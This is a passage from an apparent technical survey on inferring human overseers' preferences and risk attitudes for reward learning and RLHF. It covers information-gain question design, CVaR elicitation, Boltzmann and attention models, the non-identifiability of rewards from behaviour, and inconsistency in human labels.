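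### Choosing the next question by information gain

A developer who asks questions can state the odds in them, which reduces the confusion between beliefs and risk attitude that affected the driving game. Expected information gain is a standard way to compare possible questions. It measures how much an answer should reduce our uncertainty on average:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

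The sum is over the possible answers. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the candidate explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). Entropy is 2 bits when four candidates are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose we know that an overseer judges risks by CVaR, and that her level is 100%, 50%, 20% or 10%, each equally likely. To avoid a 5% chance of 100 hours' work, she would accept a sure delay of up to 5, 10, 25 or 50 hours respectively. We can ask her whether she would accept a particular delay. The last column of the next table assumes that she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

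| Delay in the question | Levels at which she would accept | Gain if she never errs | Gain with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | All four | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 7 hours | 50%, 20% and 10% | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 15 hours | 20% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 60 hours | None | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The question about 15 hours is the best of these because it divides the candidates in half. If she never errs, a second question identifies her level. Robertson and colleagues' method of halving the range after each answer follows the same principle.

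Information gain is also lower for questions that are hard to answer. A delay of 24 hours divides the candidates the same way as 15 hours. But if her level is 20%, she would accept up to 25 hours, and might find the choice so close that she answers at random. Even if she answered perfectly at the other three levels, the gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.70. We should therefore choose a delay that is between the candidates' thresholds but not close to any of them.

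The most informative question is not always the most useful one. If the agent only ever faces 5% risks that a two-hour backup would remove, an overseer at any of the four levels would want the backup, so learning her level wouldn't change what the agent does. The calculation also depends on the list of candidates. A language model that interviews people, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, could suggest candidates the developer had missed and put the chosen question into ordinary words.

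### Looking for unexplored parts of the envelope

Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to the risk envelope by letting the learner influence which situation the person faces next. Otherwise, many observed actions would rule out only distributions that earlier actions had already ruled out. In a driving task, for example, the learner controls the leading car.

The costs of an action under each outcome determine the direction of the line along which it cuts the envelope. For each manoeuvre the leading car might make, the algorithm samples possible responses from the driver and calculates the directions of the resulting cuts. It gives the manoeuvre a higher score if these differ from the directions of earlier cuts that removed something. It then chooses a manoeuvre at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This method searches for new directions rather than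 calculating expected information gain, and it takes little computation because the algorithm doesn't have to work out each cut in full.

Chen and colleagues compared this active sampling method with random sampling on six simulated systems, each with a simulated expert, and ran each method 30 times per system. Predictions improved faster with active sampling and varied less between runs.

They also had people follow a car in a driving simulator, but did not compare the two methods there because participants tended to change their driving style between runs. Instead, they analysed one continuous run in which the leading car's manoeuvres had fixed probabilities. The most informative moment came when a participant kept driving fast while closing in on the leading car, which suggests that the participant thought it was unlikely to brake. At that point, the active method would have set the leading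 car's probabilities to 42% for accelerating, 38% for keeping speed and 20% for braking. This illustrates how the method would have acted, but it isn't evidence that active sampling learns faster from people.

Active sampling may also change the risk attitude it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues assume that the envelope stays fixed, but acknowledge that people adapt to what they see. If an agent showed an overseer unusually many near-disasters because they were informative, she might conclude that disasters were common and become more cautious.

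### Gambles designed to separate candidates

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the learner designs the whole environment in each round by setting the probability of every outcome under every action, and the person chooses the action she considers best. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure made up of CVaRs at different levels. For decisions that continue over time, each candidate also has a discount factor, which sets how much less future costs count.

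For any two different candidate risk attitudes, there is provably an environment in which overseers with those attitudes would choose differently. For example, a choice between a certain 30-hour delay and a 5% chance of a 100-hour delay distinguishes CVaR at 20% from CVaR at 10%. An overseer who uses CVaR at 20% would take the gamble, because she treats it as equivalent to a 25-hour delay. An overseer who uses CVaR at 10% would take the certain delay, because she treats the gamble as equivalent to a 50-hour delay.

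The proof requires at least two actions and three outcomes with different losses, along with some technical conditions. If there were only two possible losses, everyone would choose the action with the lower chance of the larger loss, whatever their risk attitude. The example above meets the requirement for three outcomes, with losses of 0, 30 and 100 hours.

After N rounds, the learner gives each candidate a weight proportional to

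exp(−k × (regret₁ + … + regret_N))

Here regretₙ is how much worse the person's choice in round n was than the best available one, according to that candidate. The constant k controls how quickly the learner becomes confident. The true candidate always has zero regret because the person is assumed to choose optimally. If k is 4 and a wrong candidate's regret is 0.1, its weight relative to the true one falls by about a third in that round.

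Cheng and colleagues prove that, if the environments are drawn at random, the true candidate's share of the weight approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows. The formula suggests that if a wrong candidate's average regret per question is m, its weight relative to the true one falls roughly as e^(−kmN). With k at 4 and m at 0.1, ten questions reduce the relative weight to about 2%. If m is only 0.001, because the candidates are very similar or the questions rarely separate them, the same reduction takes 1,000 questions.

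In simulations with 36 candidates, the learner needed up to 5,000 rounds of random questions to identify the right one. It was much faster with questions chosen to best separate either the two leading candidates or all candidates on average. A higher k made the learner confident sooner but increased the risk of settling on the wrong candidate.

If the costs are known, one question could in theory be enough to identify an overseer's risk attitude. Cheng and colleagues prove that a question with as many options as there are candidate risk attitudes can distinguish all of them. In their construction, 36 candidates would need 36 options spread over 73 possible losses, and few overseers would want to read a question that long.

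The experiments used only simulated agents, which always chose optimally. Each question had just two options, partly because people might make mistakes with more. When the true risk attitude was missing from the list of candidates, the learner eventually became confident in the closest one if the questions were designed, but failed to settle on any if they were random.

High confidence therefore doesn't prove that the list contains the right kind of explanation. Carol, who treats a 5% risk as if it were 20% and a 1% risk as if it were 12%, does not follow CVaR at any single level. If asked about 5% risks, she would seem to count only the worst 25% of cases, but if asked about 1% risks, she would seem to count only the worst 8%. A developer who asked about only one of these risks would have no reason to doubt the level they inferred.

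## What the inference assumes about rationality

To infer an overseer's preferences from her choices, we must assume how her preferences lead to her choices. Inverse decision theory assumes that she minimises her expected cost, and Cheng and colleagues assume that she never picks an option when a better one is available. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call such an assumption a behavioural model, a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. Inference runs this function backwards. If the overseer actually chooses in some other way, the model is misspecified.

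### Careful overseers and careless ones

The usual model of an overseer who sometimes makes mistakes is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(β × reward), where β is the same rationality parameter as in the prospect-theory model. With two options, this gives

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an adjustable β.

| β | Reward of A | Reward of B | β × difference | Chance that she picks A |
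|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 73% |

Doubling β and halving every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward. This does little harm for a single overseer with a constant β, since rewards of 2 and 1 rank policies the same way as rewards of 1 and 0.5. Halving the rewards has the same effect in training as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the developer can adjust that penalty to compensate.

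The ambiguity matters more when a developer wants to know the stakes. Suppose Fiona is careful, with a β of 2, and the backup is worth 1 point more to her than an immediate migration. Grace is careless, with a β of 0.2, and the backup is worth 10 points more to her. Both pick it 88% of the time. To tell them apart, the developer needs something that fixes the scale, such as another task whose rewards are already known. Even then, the developer must assume that each is equally careful in both tasks.

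### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Boltzmann rationality allows for random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing what kind of mistakes a person makes. They model the person as a reward function and a planner, which contains all her rationality and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. They also assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

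Consider the overseer who asks for a backup whenever the risk of losing the data is at least 5%. All four of these pairs predict her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Minimises expected cost | Losing the data is as bad as 20 delays |
| Follows the 5% rule whatever the reward | Nothing matters to her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for whatever she in fact does |
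| Picks whatever she likes least | She enjoys delays, and enjoys losing data 20 times as much |

We could add a pair for any other reward function by combining it with a planner that ignores rewards and follows the 5% rule. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an AI agent does on her behalf, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

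Most people would choose the first pair in the table and might say that it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour it. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
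2. The second and third pairs need only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code, so they are among the simplest.
3. A reasonable pair also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are, so it is more complex.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes almost no extra code, so a reasonable reward function is about as simple as its exact opposite.

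The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to the complexity of known biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the details don't follow from behaviour alone. The third step seems doubtful for an overseer as regular as the one in the table. But the fourth step is enough to show that simplicity can't guide the inference, because an agent that can't distinguish her reward function from its opposite can't safely act on either.

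One reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so we could design a language in which the reasonable pair is very short. But to do that, we would have to know already which pair was reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, since the degenerate pairs (those in the second and third rows, and the third with its signs reversed) can run about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

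Observing how a person reaches her decisions might help us infer her preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently, and she holds a full house that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. If Alice calls, she may want to win money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he does. If we could see that she calculated the odds from the cards, we would favour the first explanation. But to see this, we would need to know which processes in her brain represent cards and which represent Bob's manner.

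In practice, we would watch Alice in other games, perhaps one in which she knew Bob's hand, and most observers would agree about what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. For the database overseer, it would help a great deal to assume that she doesn't systematically choose what she likes least, and that she prefers keeping the data when she knows the outcome for certain.

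Developers usually restrict the planner instead. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes making the planner more realistic either by adding details such as known biases by hand or by learning the behavioural model from data. Learning the model also requires some restriction. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Inverse decision theory also restricts the decision rules it considers. A narrow class of planners may exclude the real one, but the developer may notice when no planner in the class fits the overseer's choices.

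### When a difference is hard to see

A fairly narrow class of planners can still be too broad. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, keeps the Boltzmann model but lets attention vary from one pair to the next. The log odds of a choice are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. In Xing's model,

log odds of picking A over B = η + β(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward the overseer would assign after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how much attention she gives to this pair, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the one in a familiar format. The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather only as much information as is worth the effort. Under that theory, β is one divided by the effort needed to gather information.

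If an overseer picks each of two answers half the time, the answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a dangerous error that few people would notice. A standard reward model gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

Xing gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose they are migration plans A, B and C, in that order. Plans B and C are versions of the same script, so the overseer easily notices that C lacks a safety check. Plan A is the best, but she finds its format hard to read.

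| Pair | Difference in reward | β | How often she picks the better plan | Prediction of the fitted Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

She usually picks the better plan in every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so training would favour B. As with the Borda count, this happens because B beats the other plans 64% of the time on average, and A only 60%. The earlier example of this kind of error came from pooling overseers with different values, but here it arises with a single overseer whose values are consistent.

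No set of scores could fit all three proportions. If scores explained her choices, the log odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log odds of A over C. In the example, they add up to 2.4 (0.4 + 2), but the log odds of A over C are 0.4.

A more flexible model would fit the choices but could not recover the rewards. Xing's construction is simple. Choose any rewards and any attention levels, then set the default for each pair to

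η = observed log odds − β × difference in reward

Suppose someone claims that C is the best plan and A the worst, with rewards of 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A, and that β is always 1. This claim fits the overseer's choices exactly if the defaults are 1.4 for A over B, 2.4 for A over C and 3 for B over C.

If we rule out defaults, her choices determine the ranking, but not how much better one plan is than another. She would make the same choices if Plan A were worth 101 points instead of 2 and she paid about a hundredth as much attention to its advantage over B, so more labels or a larger network would not help us tell the two explanations apart.

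Even when a developer knows the attention level, low attention makes labels much less informative. Xing proves a lower bound on how many labels it takes to tell which of two options is better. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, a developer needs at least 4 labels if β times the difference in value between the options is 1, and at least 325 if it is 0.1.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Any single set of scores left at least 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where one set of scores produced the votes. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008), but the evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half wins (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that differences in taste could also explain the gap, because the votes came from many people and covered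 many prompts.

Xing proposes separating reward from attention by recording how long people take and how much effort they put in, and by finding ways to raise their attention on the comparisons that matter most. The evidence for using response times comes from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for one choice.

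This shows that response times contain information that choices lack, but the experiment did not include the cases that worry Xing, where a large difference is hard to notice. An overseer who misses a dangerous error may take just as long as one who correctly judges two answers equal. Giving some overseers extra time or help in finding errors would be more informative. If their choices on a pair then moved well away from 50–50, the difference was probably hard to see rather than small.

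### What overseers expect to happen next

An overseer who pays full attention may still judge more than she can see. The regret model from the simulated delivery task, which Knox and colleagues proposed, scores each action by its advantage:

advantage = Q − V

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes this action and then behaves optimally, and V is the total it can expect if it behaves optimally from the start. The advantage, Q − V, is therefore 0 for an optimal action and negative for a mistake. The model adds up the advantages in each clip and uses the sums in the Boltzmann formula in place of the rewards.

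The regret model assumes that overseers expect the agent to act optimally after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal agent with the agent the overseer has in mind. In its example, a car can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road further away. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one who might swerve.

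Suppose an immediate migration always damages a few records, which the agent must then repair. The overseer loses nothing if the repair succeeds and 100 points if it fails. She loses 10 points if the agent makes a backup first. If she expects every repair to succeed, she prefers the immediate migration. If she thinks 30% of repairs fail, she expects to lose 30 points on average by migrating immediately, so she picks the backup. A developer who assumed that she expected optimal behaviour would have to conclude that she enjoys the delay caused by the backup.

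According to Dandekar and colleagues, overseers should ideally judge by the best policy that training can produce from their comparisons, even though that policy may be far from optimal. They prove that if an overseer's estimate of one action's long-run value differs from this ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error. The proof assumes comparisons of single actions, labels without mistakes, and a policy that stores a separate decision for every situation.

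They then trained agents in a small grid world with cliffs, using simulated overseers. Each agent sometimes acted at random, and each overseer assumed a certain rate of random actions when judging. The table shows the average total reward after training.

| Rate the overseer assumed | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
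| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four actual rates. The exception was 10%, where overseers who wrongly assumed a perfect agent did better than those with accurate beliefs. At 30%, the advantage of accurate beliefs over assuming perfection was within the margins of error. Accuracy seems to help in general, but the theory doesn't explain the whole pattern.

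Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about an agent change people's preferences. Some participants first watched a self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of new videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

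After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers compared 46 participants in each group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Participants' comments suggest that the crash video lowered their opinion of the car's abilities, although watching a crash could also make people more cautious about driving in general. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the results may not apply to hesitant overseers.

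Overseers face a similar problem when they judge a language model's unfinished reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people imagine how the reasoning will continue and compare it with what the model could have written instead. They measure the regret of a step as the best value achievable from the point before it, minus the value of taking the step and then continuing as the model that wrote the text would.

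Suppose a step in a proof leads to the right answer 95% of the time if a perfect solver continues, but 40% of the time if the model does. For another step, the figures are 80% and 75%. A judge who expects perfect continuations prefers the first step. Kim and colleagues' definition, ignoring their penalty for drifting from the starting model, gives the first step a regret of 0.55 and the second 0.20, so the second is better.

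Kim and colleagues report that their training method gives consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. This supports the method but does not show that people judge by regret, because a training objective can work well without matching how the labellers made their judgements. The driving experiment is more direct evidence that expectations affect judgements.

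### How much a wrong model costs

Skalse and Abate studied how much a wrong behavioural model can distort the inferred reward function. Suppose the observer assumes the person follows model f, but the person follows model g. They call f robust to this mistake, within a margin ε, only if every reward function the observer might infer is within ε of the true one. Their main measure of distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. Measuring distance by subtracting the rewards would be misleading, because a reward function and the same function with every reward doubled can be far apart even though the same behaviour is best under both.

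Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in inverse reinforcement learning. The choice of model also matters when learning from comparisons. Suppose an overseer picks the better answer 94% of the time in one pair and 70% in another. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives reward differences of 2.75 and 0.85, so the first improvement seems 3.2 times as large as the second. If we assume, like Christiano and colleagues, that she answers at random 10% of the time, the differences become 4.49 and 0.96, and the ratio rises to 4.7. A developer who used these differences to measure stakes would get different results from the same labels.

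Skalse and Abate's definition is demanding because a model fails if it gives a bad result for even one possible reward function. A developer who knows more about what overseers could plausibly want might do better, and the definition allows for this because it applies to whatever set of reward functions the observer considers possible.

β is the easiest parameter to get wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found, in simulations and a study with human participants, that overestimating people's rationality can severely damage reward learning. To see why, suppose one answer is either 1 point better or 1 point worse than another, and we consider the two possibilities equally likely. The overseer's β is 1, so she picks the worse answer 27% of the time. When she does, a single pick makes us 73% confident in the wrong conclusion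 if we know her β, but 99.3% confident if we assume it is 5.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β from data for each type of feedback instead of using a default. Estimating it improved learning even when people made systematic mistakes, which the Boltzmann model does not allow for. They also found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people acted very poorly, even with the same β for both.

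A person's mistakes can make her reward easier to infer if the learner knows how she errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), compared inference from rational and irrational people, giving the learner the correct model of the person in each case. In all three environments they tested, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better inference than perfect rationality. One reason is that an irrational person's behaviour may depend on her reward in situations where a rational person's does not.

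For example, suppose setting up automatic backups would take an unpleasant afternoon and save 500 hours over the coming years, 5 of them this week. A rational overseer sets them up whether she minds that afternoon as much as 1 hour's work or as much as 20. A short-sighted overseer who considers only this week sets them up only if she minds it less than 5 hours' work, so we learn more from her choice about how much she minds it.

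Chan and colleagues find this encouraging, because learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. But their result depends on having the right model of the irrationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that we cannot learn that model from behaviour alone.

### Lowering β where bias seems likely

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the overseer's choice, and then

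β = σ(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ sets where β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.02, so the second has almost no effect on the reward model. The estimate depends on the answer the overseer chose as well as the question, so if she avoids a common mistake on a tricky question, her choice keeps its full weight.

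They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. No human overseers took part, and the researchers created the labels themselves, usually with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. On the larger dataset, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to about 2%, while training with a varying β raised it to 67.6%.

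Other fixed values of β did no better than 1. We would expect this from the scale ambiguity, since a constant β rescales all the scores but cannot reverse the majority's choice. The varying β worked because the judge added information about which answers were wrong. For types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, training with a varying β beat the baseline by over 80 percentage points. For types it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

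In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumptions. These are fairly uncontroversial when there is a correct answer, as in probability puzzles, but there is none for most judgements of a chatbot's answers. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as an open problem and suggests weighting labels by the overseers' own confidence instead. This would let overseers decide what counts as a mistake, but it would not correct an overseer who is confidently wrong.

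Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic for a language model to overrule what people say they prefer. This danger is greater for risk attitudes than for probability puzzles. Their paper cites people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains as one way expressed preferences may differ from real intentions. But an overseer who asks for a backup because she minds losses more than gains may consider that a good reason. If the language model classed it as a bias, training would discard the comparisons that showed how she treats risk.

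## What the inference assumes about consistency

An overseer who is biased, inattentive or careless may still have a single reward function behind her choices, and the usual models of rationality assume that she does. This requires her choices to be consistent, which can mean that she gives the same answer when a question is repeated, that her preferences aren't circular, that the wording of a question makes no difference, or that her choices between gambles obey the independence axiom. She can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and each failure undermines a different inference.

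### The same answer twice

The Bradley-Terry model allows for some changes of mind because it treats every choice as partly random. If an overseer picks A over B with probability p each time, her answers on two occasions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% when p is 90%, and 61% when p is 73%, which is the value of p when A scores one point higher than B. A developer can ask some questions twice to check whether the answers change about as often as the model predicts.

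Lasting changes in her choices distort the results more. If she always picks A in March and always picks B in April, the fitted scores will be equal, as they would be for someone with no preference. If she demands backups from a 5% risk upwards in March and from 20% upwards in April, her choices imply, under inverse decision theory, that the data is worth 20 delays in March and 5 in April, so no single value explains the whole log. Repetition therefore matters most for inferences drawn from one person's answers over time, such as personal rewards, cost thresholds and risk attitudes.

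### A cycle that no score can represent

Suppose an overseer compares three migration plans, two at a time, on speed, safety and ease of checking, and each time picks the plan that is better on at least two of these criteria. The table shows how the plans rank.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Suppose an overseer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores that matched these preferences would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If she chooses according to these preferences 90% of the time and the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair.

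The model does even worse if the dataset leaves out the pair of A and C. It then puts A 2.2 points above B and B 2.2 points above C, and predicts that she will pick A over C 99% of the time, when she would actually pick C 90% of the time. Without transitivity there is no ranking to learn, and so no intervals between scores.

A single cycle, however, is weak evidence that an overseer's preferences are inconsistent. If she finds three plans equally good and answers at random, her three answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. A group can also produce a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. To find a real cycle, a developer would have to ask one person about all three pairs several times. The misfit that Xing found in the Chatbot Arena votes might come from cycles in individual voters' preferences, but pooled votes cannot show this.

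### The same question in other words

Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate. An overseer might likewise approve a migration that "keeps all the data in 95% of cases" and refuse one that "loses data in 5% of cases".

Wording matters most for inferences about gains and losses, because it can move the reference point. Suppose a plan takes three hours. If the overseer reads that such jobs usually take four, she may see the plan as a gain of one hour. If she reads that they usually take two, she may see it as a loss of one hour. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the plan is worth 1 in the first case and −2.25 in the second. A developer who didn't record what she read could not estimate her loss aversion from these judgments.

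An overseer's apparent preference can depend on the form of the answer as well as the wording of the question. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people sometimes prefer A to B in a direct choice but put a higher price on B. If an overseer does this, a developer can fit a utility scale to her choices or to her prices, but no single scale will fit both.

### The Allais choices

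The best-known violation of the independence axiom comes from the economist Maurice Allais. It can be shown with a lottery of 100 equally likely tickets and two separate choices, first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
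| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because it makes them rich for certain, and D over C because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But on the 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under the independence axiom, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

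To see the conflict in numbers, set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, and call the utility of $5 million v. Choosing A implies

1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so v < 1.1

Choosing D implies

0.10v > 0.11, so v > 1.1

No utility function satisfies both. A developer would infer a v below 1.1 from the first question alone and a v above 1.1 from the second alone. The same problem affects every method that assumes expected utility to turn choices under risk into numbers, including Ramsey's procedure and inverse decision theory.

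Probability weighting can accommodate both choices. Prelec's formula with γ = 0.61 gives weights of 0.190, 0.198 and 0.941 to probabilities of 10%, 11% and 99%. Choosing A then implies 1 > 0.190v + (0.941 − 0.190), so v is below 1.31. Choosing D implies 0.190v > 0.198, so v is above 1.04, and any value between these bounds fits both choices. A lower rationality parameter would be the wrong fix for an overseer who makes these two choices every time, because it would predict that her choices vary on repetition.

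### What happens when people rate the same thing again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF labels may not reflect genuine preferences, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine them. They looked for contradictions in two datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful a prompt was. The researchers counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if one person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

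Both counts include differences that people may have had good reasons for. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts or the answers differed. PluriHarms had seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases, the overseer gave that prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected.

The stricter tests are more convincing. They used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent. Overseers' two scores for a pair differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. With only three pairs, the percentages could easily be different for other topics.

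The strictest test left 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave different scores to identical answers from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four kinds and suggested how to treat each.

| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
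| Constructed preference: the person forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the answer or the task | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen people |
| Genuine preference, though not yet settled | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

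The researchers inferred the kind largely from the content. For example, they found no plausible basis for a preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. That seems reasonable, but it means the match between content and kind results partly from how they classified the cases. The 44 cases also provide no evidence of how common each kind is among answers that happened to agree.

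Repeating a question may not reveal that overseers interpret it differently. One overseer may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each may answer with perfect consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups interpret an item differently.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

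If some overseers contradict themselves more than others, a developer could exclude them. To rank people, Ghafouri and colleagues used three language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and each theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

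The random sets contain as many scores as the theme. A ratio far below 1 means she scores prompts within a theme similarly. The researchers interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, since the theme seems to make no difference to her scores. Most people's average ratio was below 1.

Overseers below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the inconsistent overseers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

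In the abstract they describe the 13.2 points as an effect of filtering, but it is the gap between two halves of the group. If the halves are equally large, excluding one would move the average by about 6.6 points. They also don't explain how they got 18.6% from the counts in their simulation, which drew five overseers at a time. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the consistent half and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. They don't report how many verdicts a randomly chosen half would have changed.

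A more serious difficulty is that the ratio does not compare a person's repeated answers to the same question. Suppose Helen and Irene each rate five privacy prompts that range from a question about a chief executive's degree to a request for a child's school records. Helen objects to them all and gives scores of 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, with a variance of 12.5. Irene scores them by how sensitive the information is, giving 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 1,000. If random sets of scores have an average variance of 1,000 for both, Helen's ratio is about 0.01 and Irene's is 1. Irene's preferences would count as weak or absent, even though she might give the same scores if asked again.

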